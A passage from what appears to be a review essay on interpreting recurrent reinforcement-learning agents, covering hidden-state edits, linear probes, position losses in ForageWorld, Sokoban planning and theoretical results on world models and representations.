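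Copying the whole decision state reproduced 73% to 100% of the effect, while the decoded direction accounted for less than 3% at any layer. With the person out of view, it accounted for at most 5% at the final state. Shifting the activity along the decoded direction never produced more corrective turns, and erasing that direction changed their share by at most one percentage point. The models could therefore encode a useful quantity in an easily decoded form and barely use it. Zlotnikov and colleagues note that they tested only a linear direction, so the models might still use a nonlinear or distributed code.

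After further training, some versions of one model learned to state their own motion and the person's side in words before acting. Swapping left and right in these statements reversed the first turn in 68% to 84% of events, yet the decoded direction still accounted for less than 1% of the mirrored rotation's effect. Information about motion now reached the action by another route, which a test of the decoded direction alone would have missed.

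An intervention should also be judged by its effect on something the network itself computes. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a recurrent network that predicts what happens next in simple control tasks. A probe could recover how often the network had recently been surprised. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden state lowered the probe's score by 0.59, and replacing the value along that direction with values from other real states lowered it by 0.76. Both effects were larger than those of 50 random directions. However, moving a hidden state along a probe's own weights necessarily changes that probe's score, and few random directions would do the same. The network's next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of five training runs, so the evidence that the network uses this information is weak.

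### Transplanting the memory of a maze

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) transplanted hidden states between agents that navigate 10 by 10 mazes. Each agent sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. It attempts the same maze repeatedly and keeps its hidden state between attempts, so it can remember what it has learned. An agent that started with an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle on the best route. An agent given the hidden state of one that had already settled on that route typically needed about 50.

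To find out which part of the hidden state mattered, Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden state that vary most closely with the shape of the agent's route. They kept the directions with the highest correlations and replaced the rest with random numbers, and the agent still needed about 50 steps. When they scrambled only those directions, it needed about 250 again. They conclude that these directions are necessary and sufficient for the benefit.

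Testing both halves of the state is good design, because general disruption can't easily explain why scrambling one half hurt and scrambling the other didn't. But the researchers don't state how many directions they kept. If they kept most of them, it isn't surprising that scrambling the rest did no harm. They also report the peaks of histograms from a single type of agent. Transplanting memories from other mazes would help show whether the benefit comes from knowing the particular route.

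The result concerns memory for a whole route, of which the agent's current position may be only a small part. It does show that editing a recurrent policy's memory can produce a large, specific change in its behaviour over many steps.

### Effects that fade or come later

An edit can have no effect at first and still change later actions through the recurrent weights, or it can have a brief effect that fades. In Aadithiyan's network, the effect on the probe's score faded by about 5% per step, so half was gone after 13 or 14 steps. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states of trained agents, the states soon returned to their usual path in most tasks, but took much longer in two arcade games with many moving objects. Researchers who edit the state once and look for an effect 100 steps later may miss a brief effect on the agent's actions.

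In a path integrator, a 20-cell error introduced by the edit should remain until a familiar landmark corrects it. Researchers can check this by continuing to decode position after the edit. If the decoded position returns to the true one within a few steps with no familiar landmarks in view, the network has probably restored it from another copy.

These effects are best measured in two stages. First, the edited and unedited copies receive the same recorded observations, so any difference in their action probabilities comes from the edit. Then both run freely from the same point, which shows how far the effect grows once their paths separate.

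### A worked case with a known hidden state

Allchin combined reward, decoding and edits in tasks simple enough that the best possible performance can be calculated. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. In a counter of size 3, for example, the symbols are binary digits, and the state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3. A new digit $a$ changes the state from $q$ to $(2q + a) \bmod 3$. After the digits 1, 1 and 0, which are binary for 6, the state is 0.

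The agent chooses about half the digits, and the environment draws the others at random. The agent sees every digit, whether it controls the current step and how much time remains, but never the state. It earns 1 if the final state is 0 and nothing otherwise. To steer the counter, it has to keep a running remainder, much as a path integrator keeps a running total of movements. (A counter of size 2 is an exception, because only the last digit matters.)

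Allchin scored each agent by dividing its success rate by that of an ideal agent. If $V(q, r)$ is the ideal agent's chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and $c$ is the probability that it controls a step, then

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the next state. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in a winning state and 0 in any other. In the parity task, the agent wins if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. With $c = 0.5$, the ideal agent controls the last digit half the time and then always wins, and otherwise it wins half the time, so its success rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which gives a normalised reward of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. Without this calculation, 0.67 might look like partial success.

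Each agent had a GRU with 128 units, and most trained with PPO for about 384,000 episodes. Allchin used a linear probe to try to recover the true state from the policy's internal activity, and reports the probe gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus that of always guessing the most common state. In a separate capacity check, the same kind of network learned to predict the state from random sequences, with the correct answers as targets. Its accuracy reached 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those used in training. Insufficient network size therefore would not explain a reward-trained agent's failure to encode the state.

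Allchin also trained agents with an auxiliary loss for predicting the true state, the equivalent of a position loss. The table gives averages over five seeds:

| Counter size | Normalised reward without the loss | Change in reward with the loss | Probe gap without the loss, as a share of the gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.52 |
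| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.31 |

The loss made almost no difference to reward at sizes 2 and 3, where agents trained on reward alone already did well. At size 11 it raised the normalised reward from 0.46 to about 0.89. The benefit doesn't rise smoothly with size, and reward at the middle sizes varied a lot between seeds, but the trend resembles the ForageWorld result, where the position loss helped only in large arenas. The result at size 2 is closest to a dissociation, because the loss slightly improved decoding without changing reward.

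Another comparison shows that agents with similar reward in training can perform differently when they have to keep track of the state for longer. In the counter of size 5, Allchin gave agents an extra signal that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Agents that only saw the signal scored 0.90, and agents that also learned to predict it scored 0.93, with a larger probe gap (0.47 instead of 0.38). On sequences much longer than those in training, they scored 0.61 and 0.80, respectively.

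To test whether the policies used the decoded state, Allchin edited the agents' internal activity along the decoded direction and checked whether the most likely action became the one the automaton's rules predict. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last digit should choose 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so changing the decoded state from odd to even should change its choice from 1 to 0. In seven agents trained with an auxiliary loss, the edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions of the same size, so those policies did use the decoded state. In the remaining cases, the agents may have relied on other copies of the state, or the edit may not have fully replaced it.

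Allchin tested agents trained on reward alone, using a task in which the state was easy to decode but the agents performed poorly. The task was to make the sequence end in 101. Across five seeds, edits produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. Edits did better than random directions in three agents but not in the other two. The seed alone can therefore affect whether a policy uses a state that a probe can decode. These agents differed from the seven above in more than the loss, so the comparison doesn't show that an auxiliary loss makes a policy more likely to use the state.

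The study may also help explain why agents in ForageWorld seem not to learn position from reward alone. In some automata, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Movement on open ground has the same property, because two agents on different cells remain on different cells after taking the same step. Of 103 new automata of this kind, 86 failed the test for learning the state from reward, compared with 20 of 50 others. Allchin suggests that later random symbols hide the effect of early choices on the final reward. The comparison with ForageWorld is loose, since agents there choose all their own moves and receive a reward at every step.

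Allchin's designed tasks have at most 11 states, mostly with two symbols, whereas a ForageWorld arena has 9,216 cells. The results also depend on the training algorithm. With a weaker one, agents on the counter of size 3 initially performed close to random play and had a probe gap of 0.02. Five times as much training raised their normalised reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and the gap to 0.34, but the extra training did nothing in the parity task. The edits tested only the next action, a much easier target than a journey of 50 steps.

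### Steering a Sokoban agent along a different route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether edits could change an agent's behaviour over whole episodes. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. It sees the whole board, so it doesn't have to remember where it is. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square. From those 32 numbers, a linear probe could predict whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which side. Another probe could predict whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction.

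The researchers built levels with a short and a long solution, using 200 to test the agent's route and 200 to test a box's route. The agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of about the same length.

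| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits from the trained probes worked much better than the random ones in every case. But the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets of random vectors must have worked quite well. Perhaps any unusual activity along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The box's route in layer 3 gives the clearest result, because random vectors almost never worked there.

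Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's planned route after the edits and found examples in which the whole plan had changed, including at squares they had not edited. This is much better evidence of planning than the ForageWorld finding that a decoder can predict future positions, because Bush and colleagues changed the decoded plan and the agent followed the new one. Their result doesn't show that a recurrent agent with a narrow view would use a code for its current position.

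### An intervention for ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not report editing their agents' hidden states, so their evidence that the agents use position is indirect. Editing those states could test this directly, and the first part of the test could use the five agents they already trained with the loss.

Trips back to the starting cell are the best ones to test first, because the agents make them regularly and reversing the signs of the position code gives the way home. Trips to food patches are harder to interpret because an agent could store the direction to a patch separately and update it as it moves. Shifting its decoded position would then not affect the trip, even if the agent relied on path integration.

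Researchers would look for moments when an agent is about 30 cells from the start, has begun to return, and has no predator in view. They would save the arena and the hidden state, then rerun the trip from that point under four conditions. For an agent that is 30 cells east of the start, the predictions are:

| Condition | Where a position-using agent should end up |
|---|---|
| No change | At the start |
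| Decoded position shifted 20 cells north | 20 cells south of the start |
| Agent itself moved 20 cells north | 20 cells north of the start |
| Both | At the start |

The last condition is the most demanding. Moving the agent makes its position code wrong, and the edit corrects it, so the two errors should cancel. A random edit is very unlikely to do that. Familiar landmarks could weaken all the effects, so it would help to start with trips through parts of the arena the agent has not seen.

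The shift should follow the direction in which hidden states actually change with position, and the controls should include both random directions and differences between real states. Repeating the test with shifts of 5, 10 and 20 cells would give a slope for each agent, which is how far its end point moves in the opposite direction for each cell of the shift. A slope near 1 would mean that the agent steers almost entirely by the edited code, and a slope near 0 that it hardly uses it. Researchers should calculate one slope per seed, since Allchin's results suggest that some agents may use the code and others may not.

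A slope near 0 would be informative only if a stronger edit changed the same trips. Researchers could make a stronger edit by replacing the agent's whole hidden state with one from another homeward trip in the same arena that began west of the start. If the agent then walks east and the smaller edit has no effect, the hidden state guides the trip, but probably not through the code the probe found. Researchers could also make this swap in agents trained without the position loss, which have no decoded direction to edit. If those agents also walked east, their hidden states would contain usable spatial information that the linear probe had missed.

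A further test could measure whether performance depends on the decoded position. Researchers would remove the position at every step for whole episodes, in arenas 24, 48 and 96 cells wide, and compare survival with that of agents given control edits of the same size. If the position code explains why the loss helps, removing it should shorten survival in the largest arena and have little effect in the smallest. If survival stays the same even after repeated removal, when a probe can no longer decode position, the benefit probably came from something else, such as better general memory. The edited agents might even do worse than agents trained without the loss, which have learned to forage without such a code.

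## Judging a learned representation

The tests described so far check whether two agents behave alike, whether a probe can recover position, and whether editing the hidden state changes where the agent goes. People often want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that an agent has learned a good map of its surroundings. Neither good performance alone nor a good probe score alone reliably supports that conclusion.

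### What each combination of results supports

The table below compares an agent trained with a position loss, or some other change, to a matched agent trained without it. "Same" behaviour means the two agents passed an equivalence test on measures the researchers named in advance. The next two columns describe only the changed agent. If a probe can't recover the agent's position, researchers have no decoded direction to edit, so they would replace the whole hidden state with one from another location.

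| Behaviour | Position decodable | Edit steers the agent | Justified conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Yes | Yes | The policy uses position, but the matched agent does as well without the change | Probe the matched agent and swap its hidden states |
| Same | Yes | No | The hidden state contains a position code that the policy probably ignores | Remove every copy a probe can find, then try larger arenas |
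| Same | No | Yes | The hidden state guides travel in a form the probe missed | Use a nonlinear probe, or decode position relative to the last lake |
| Same | No | No | There is no sign that memory guides these trips, and the task may not need it | Compare both agents in larger arenas |
| Different | Yes | Yes | The policy uses position, which may explain the difference | Remove the code and see whether the difference disappears |
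| Different | Yes | No | The change probably affected behaviour by another route | Train with a loss that needs as much memory but has another target |
| Different | No | Yes | The hidden state guides travel, but the cause of the difference is open | Use a nonlinear probe and whole-state swaps on both agents |
| Different | No | No | The difference probably has little to do with remembered position | Train more seeds and compare several stages of training |

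Behaviour and representation would be most clearly dissociated if two agents behaved the same, but one had a position code that its policy did not use and the other had no such code. They can also be dissociated when the first agent's policy does use the code, if the second agent performs equally well by other means.

A "yes" is easier to establish than a "no", because probes and edits can both miss a code that the policy uses.

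ForageWorld did not edit the agents' hidden states, so its results in large arenas fit both rows where behaviour differs and position can be decoded. Either the policy uses position, or the loss helped in some other way.

### From good behaviour to a good representation

Perhaps an agent that performs well enough must have learned something accurate about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a strong result of this kind. They consider an agent that receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy alone then determines the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

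$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent can handle 50 sub-goals in a row, a 50% transition probability can be recovered to within about 11 percentage points. With 5,000 sub-goals, the error is at most about 1 percentage point.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, suppose a step onto ice succeeds only some of the time. One could ask the agent to succeed either on at most $k$ of its next 50 attempts or on more than $k$, and its first action would show which it had chosen. If a competent agent switches its choice when $k$ reaches about 30, the step must succeed about 60% of the time. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, a similar method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

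The theorem has limits that matter for foraging. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, so the agent never has to work out where it is. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. The theorem establishes that the policy contains this information, but it doesn't establish that the agent plans with it.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a result about memory that comes closer to foraging. Their agent can see its state but not which of several versions of the environment it is in. If two versions require different actions at the same state, a nearly optimal agent must arrive there with different memories. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, is at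 least

$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i} g}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the state, $t_i$ is the arrival time in version $i$, and $g$ is the return lost by choosing wrongly there.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.9$, $g = 0.2$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the distance must be at least 0.88 if the agent arrives after 10 steps in both versions. If it arrives after 500 steps, the bound is zero, because a mistake so late in the episode hardly lowers the discounted return. The theorem therefore guarantees little about memories that matter only after a long journey.

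A forager faces a similar problem when two places look the same but the nearest food lies west of one and east of the other. A good forager's memory must distinguish the two places, but it only needs to record whether the food is to the west or the east. Neither theorem implies that the hidden state contains coordinates, let alone in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

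Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other. They called this the contravariance principle. It would help explain why networks trained on demanding tasks often develop activity similar to that in animal brains. It also suggests that dissociations should be easier to find in small arenas, where more strategies earn a good reward.

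Their argument was informal, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of it. Suppose a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's, both at a given layer and at the next. The theorem then gives a minimum share of individual units that must match up to scaling:

$$\text{share of matching units} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the layer must use for the task. If a layer has 512 units but the task requires the nonlinearity of only 50, the theorem guarantees a match for about 10% of the layer's units.

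A further theorem assumes agreement only at the final layer. If the earlier layers are minimal, meaning roughly that none of their units are redundant, they agree too, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi say it remains to be tested whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show how different two networks can be when they have spare capacity. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so one network draws one image. They started with a skull-drawing network that users of the website Picbreeder had evolved by repeatedly selecting images they liked. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, but new random weights, to draw the same skull.

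The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units control features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate layers contain irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network can open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes to the trained network distort the skull haphazardly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

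The disorder in the trained network's features remained when the researchers examined the activity along its principal components and changed the weights in random directions. They therefore think it unlikely that the features are orderly but spread across units in a way that a rotation would reveal. The comparison is also unusually complete because the image shows the network's output for every pixel, whereas researchers can never test an agent on every possible history.

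Still, the networks draw single images and don't act or remember anything. Much of the evidence that disorder matters comes from changing the networks' weights, which doesn't happen to an agent after training. Kumar and colleagues expect disorder to impair later learning. One could test this in foragers by moving two equally good agents to a new task and comparing how fast they adapt.

This example is consistent with the theorem about minimal networks, because the trained network contains many more distinct patterns than the task requires. The evolved network draws the same skull with 24 distinct patterns.

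### Which assumptions fit a foraging agent

A ForageWorld agent falls somewhere between these cases. It isn't myopic, since it has to find food before it starves, but it has one fixed reward rather than a large range of goals. Hunger, thirst and tiredness provide some variety by changing what it should look for. The agent sees only a small part of the arena, so the theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't apply directly. Nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, so one can't calculate how close to optimal the trained agents are.

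Pruning barely affected performance, which suggests that the network is far from minimal. The contravariance theorems therefore guarantee little about how it represents space, even if survival in a 96-cell arena is a hard task. This spare capacity is probably the main obstacle to applying the theorems, but they also concern layered networks, mainly with simpler nonlinearities than a GRU's gates.

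Good foraging is evidence of useful memory, but not of an orderly map or of coordinates. Agents without memory did much worse, so a successful agent's hidden state must contain something useful that the current view lacks. Agents trained without the position loss also foraged, even though a linear probe could find no position code in them.

### From a good probe score to a good agent

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduces an experiment with LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how a scene will change after an action. The scene is two rooms joined by a door, with a dot that moves between them. An encoder turns each picture into 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next 192 from the current ones and the action. To reach a goal, a planner tests action sequences on the predictor and carries out the best one.

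A linear probe recovered the dot's position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The dot is visible in the picture, so the encoder only had to preserve its position. The predictor in the first version of the system failed to converge. A corrected version had a prediction loss 36 times lower, but its $R^2$ differed by only 0.0006. Singh concludes that the representation was not what limited the system. The two versions' representations still differed despite their nearly equal probe scores, since the activity varied along many more directions in the corrected version (an effective rank of 68 instead of 19).

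Planning success varied far more than the probe scores did. Singh compared three trained models, including the official LeWorldModel release. When the goal was a position 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode, the corrected model reached it 94% of the time and the released one 84%. When the goal was 100 frames ahead and the planner had 150 steps, those rates fell to 26% and 14%, while the third model, whose one-step predictions were less accurate, succeeded 80% of the time. Each model was trained only once, so the exact ranking may change with more runs.

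A probe can also score well when the test itself is flawed. Singh first evaluated several models in a simplified 32-pixel version of the scene, whose pictures the encoder represented very differently from the training pictures. Planning was worse than random, yet the position probe had an $R^2$ of 0.99 throughout. Probe scores also depend partly on how the probe is fitted. Scores recorded during training ranged from 0.93 to 0.997, but the gap between the first and corrected versions almost vanished when Singh tested both in the same way.

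Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separate two things that a world model needs. Its internal state should preserve the true state of the environment, which a probe can test. Its predictions should also match the internal states that the encoder produces once the actions have actually been carried out. They measure this as

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

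where $\hat z_H$ is the internal state predicted $H$ steps ahead and $z_H$ is the one the encoder produces at that point.

One experiment, with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, showed that probes can decode the state accurately even when reward or long-range prediction is poor. Adding noise to a perfect model's predicted transitions lowered reward, but probes still recovered the state perfectly. Adding slight noise to the encoder instead could leave both reward and decoding accuracy high even as long-range prediction broke down.

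Trained models had similar problems. TD-MPC2, for example, could perform well from camera images while predicting badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its learned reward, value and policy components and planned with its predictions alone. Performance dropped sharply in two of three tasks, evidently because the removed components had been compensating for the poor predictions. In another test, reward and prediction quality were uncorrelated across 30 tasks.

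A standard recurrent forager has no separate predictor, but its position code could have a similar weakness. If familiar landmarks keep correcting the code, a probe may do well on average even though the agent is bad at path integration. Researchers could check this by scoring the probe separately where the agent crosses ground it has not seen before.

Agents may perform poorly even when they have accurate, relevant information. Yamin and colleagues trained agents in a maze with a fork, where the actions for up and down were swapped in half the episodes. When recurrent agents returned to the fork after trying one arm, a linear probe identified the version of the maze from their hidden states with 97% to 100% accuracy. Yet they reached the goal in only 75% to 78% of episodes. Recurrent agents that received the version as an input did no better, at 78%, while memoryless agents with the same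 input always succeeded. The difficulty was probably in training the recurrent agents, since all of them had the information they needed at the fork.

### When behaviour shapes the representation

Differences in how agents move can cause differences in their representations, as well as result from them. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a tree-shaped maze of 127 junctions and dead ends, with water at one dead end. Every agent had the same network and loss, and learned to predict its next location and whether it would find water there. The researchers varied only the probability $p$ that an exploring agent would switch to heading for the predicted reward.

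Agents that explored more had more orderly representations. As such an agent moved deeper into the maze, its internal state tended to change steadily in one direction, and inward and outward moves formed separate groups in its representation. Agents that often headed for the reward visited fewer branches and had less organised representations. The pattern held on average over 30 seeds. Since the researchers set $p$ themselves, the difference in behaviour must have caused the difference in representation.

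The agents that found water fastest did not have the most orderly representation. Agents that only explored predicted the maze best but had no tendency to return to the water. Agents with $p$ between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the water soonest, and those with much higher values did worse because they relied on incomplete knowledge of the maze.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice. More even coverage of the maze was associated with more orderly representations, but this does not show that one caused the other. These representations were in the network, and the result does not describe activity in the mice's brains.

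Agents trained with and without a position loss are harder to compare when their experience during training also differs. In Berg's LSTM experiment, agents with the loss ranged farther from the start. Their position code may have been better partly because they trained on more varied journeys. Replaying the same observations to both trained agents wouldn't show whether this was so, because the difference in experience arose during training.

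A fairly easy test would be to record the paths of both groups throughout training, then train new networks to predict position from each set of recordings, using the same design, loss and amount of data. If the networks trained on the wider-ranging paths developed a better position code, movement would account for part of the original difference. This explanation is less likely for the main paper's GRU agents, whose movement barely changed.

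### Position losses as an aid to monitoring

Simmons-Edler and colleagues added the position loss partly to make the hidden state easier to interpret, and describe better performance and better interpretability as "a dual benefit". The position head could also help someone monitor an agent, because it gives a running estimate of position in plain coordinates without a separate probe.

The agent's true position is often available from a simulator or a satellite receiver, so an accurate estimate of it adds little for the monitor. The estimate is most valuable when it is wrong, because the error could explain why the agent is heading the wrong way. For example, if the agent is at the start but its position head outputs a point 20 cells east, the agent may be about to walk west to find the start.

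That explanation holds only if the policy uses the code that the head reads. The position loss rewards accurate output from the head whether or not the policy uses that code. If the policy relied on a separate memory of directions to food, that memory could fail while the head's output stayed accurate, and the monitor would show no error when the agent got lost. The head's output could also be very inaccurate while the agent walked straight to its food.

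Suppose an agent gets lost on 50 of 1,000 trips, and a monitor raises an alarm on the 50 trips where the head's error is largest. If the policy steers by the decoded position, most alarms should fall on trips where the agent gets lost, but only two or three will if it steers by something else with unrelated errors. A monitor that can't distinguish these cases may be worse than no monitor, because people tend to trust coordinates they can read.

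Researchers could first look for evidence in existing recordings. On trips back to the start, an agent that steers by the decoded position should miss by the opposite of the head's error, just as it should after an edit. Such a pattern would be weaker evidence than the result of an edit, because another memory based on the same movement cues could contain the same errors. But if the misses were unrelated to the head's errors, the head would be a poor basis for monitoring.

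Another risk is that the loss makes the wrong quantity readable to the monitor. An agent's current position doesn't show where it plans to go or why. Bush and colleagues could decode and change their Sokoban agent's route, which is closer to what monitoring requires, without a loss that trained the agent to make its route readable.

### Studying behaviour and internals together

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers should study agents as neuroscientists study animals, by analysing behaviour and neural activity together. They point out that reward is a limited measure, that neural activity alone is often not enough to explain what a network computes, and that different measures of similarity between networks can lead to conflicting conclusions. In their Kempner summary, they add that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning, because an agent walking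 towards food might have planned its route, or might be choosing each step from memory or by a simple rule.

The toolkit covers the agent's goals, memory, planning horizon, movement, network capacity and internal representations. Artificial agents suit this approach because researchers can record every unit and every action, and can change the environment at will. In one variant, the agents could not harm predators. They moved in similar ways to agents that could, and survived about as long, which suggests that agents normally survive by avoiding predators rather than fighting them.

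The case for combining the two kinds of evidence is convincing, but measuring both isn't enough to connect them. The toolkit compares retrained agents instead of editing a trained agent's hidden state, and retraining changes what an agent learns and experiences as well as what it represents.

Comparisons with animals can also make a finding seem more surprising than it is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents with a position loss that used the same axes and a single head in every arena. They found that one decoder could recover an agent's position in many different arenas, and they suggest that this reflects a stable, compass-like encoding of space, similar to the way insects orient by polarised light or magnetic fields. But the loss trained the agents to encode position in a form that one decoder could use in every arena, so the result is weak evidence that foraging alone produces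 a compass-like encoding.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only PPO-based agents. They also write that their approach transfers readily to other recurrent architectures. The methods may transfer, but not all of the findings did, since the position loss affected movement differently in the LSTM and GRU agents.
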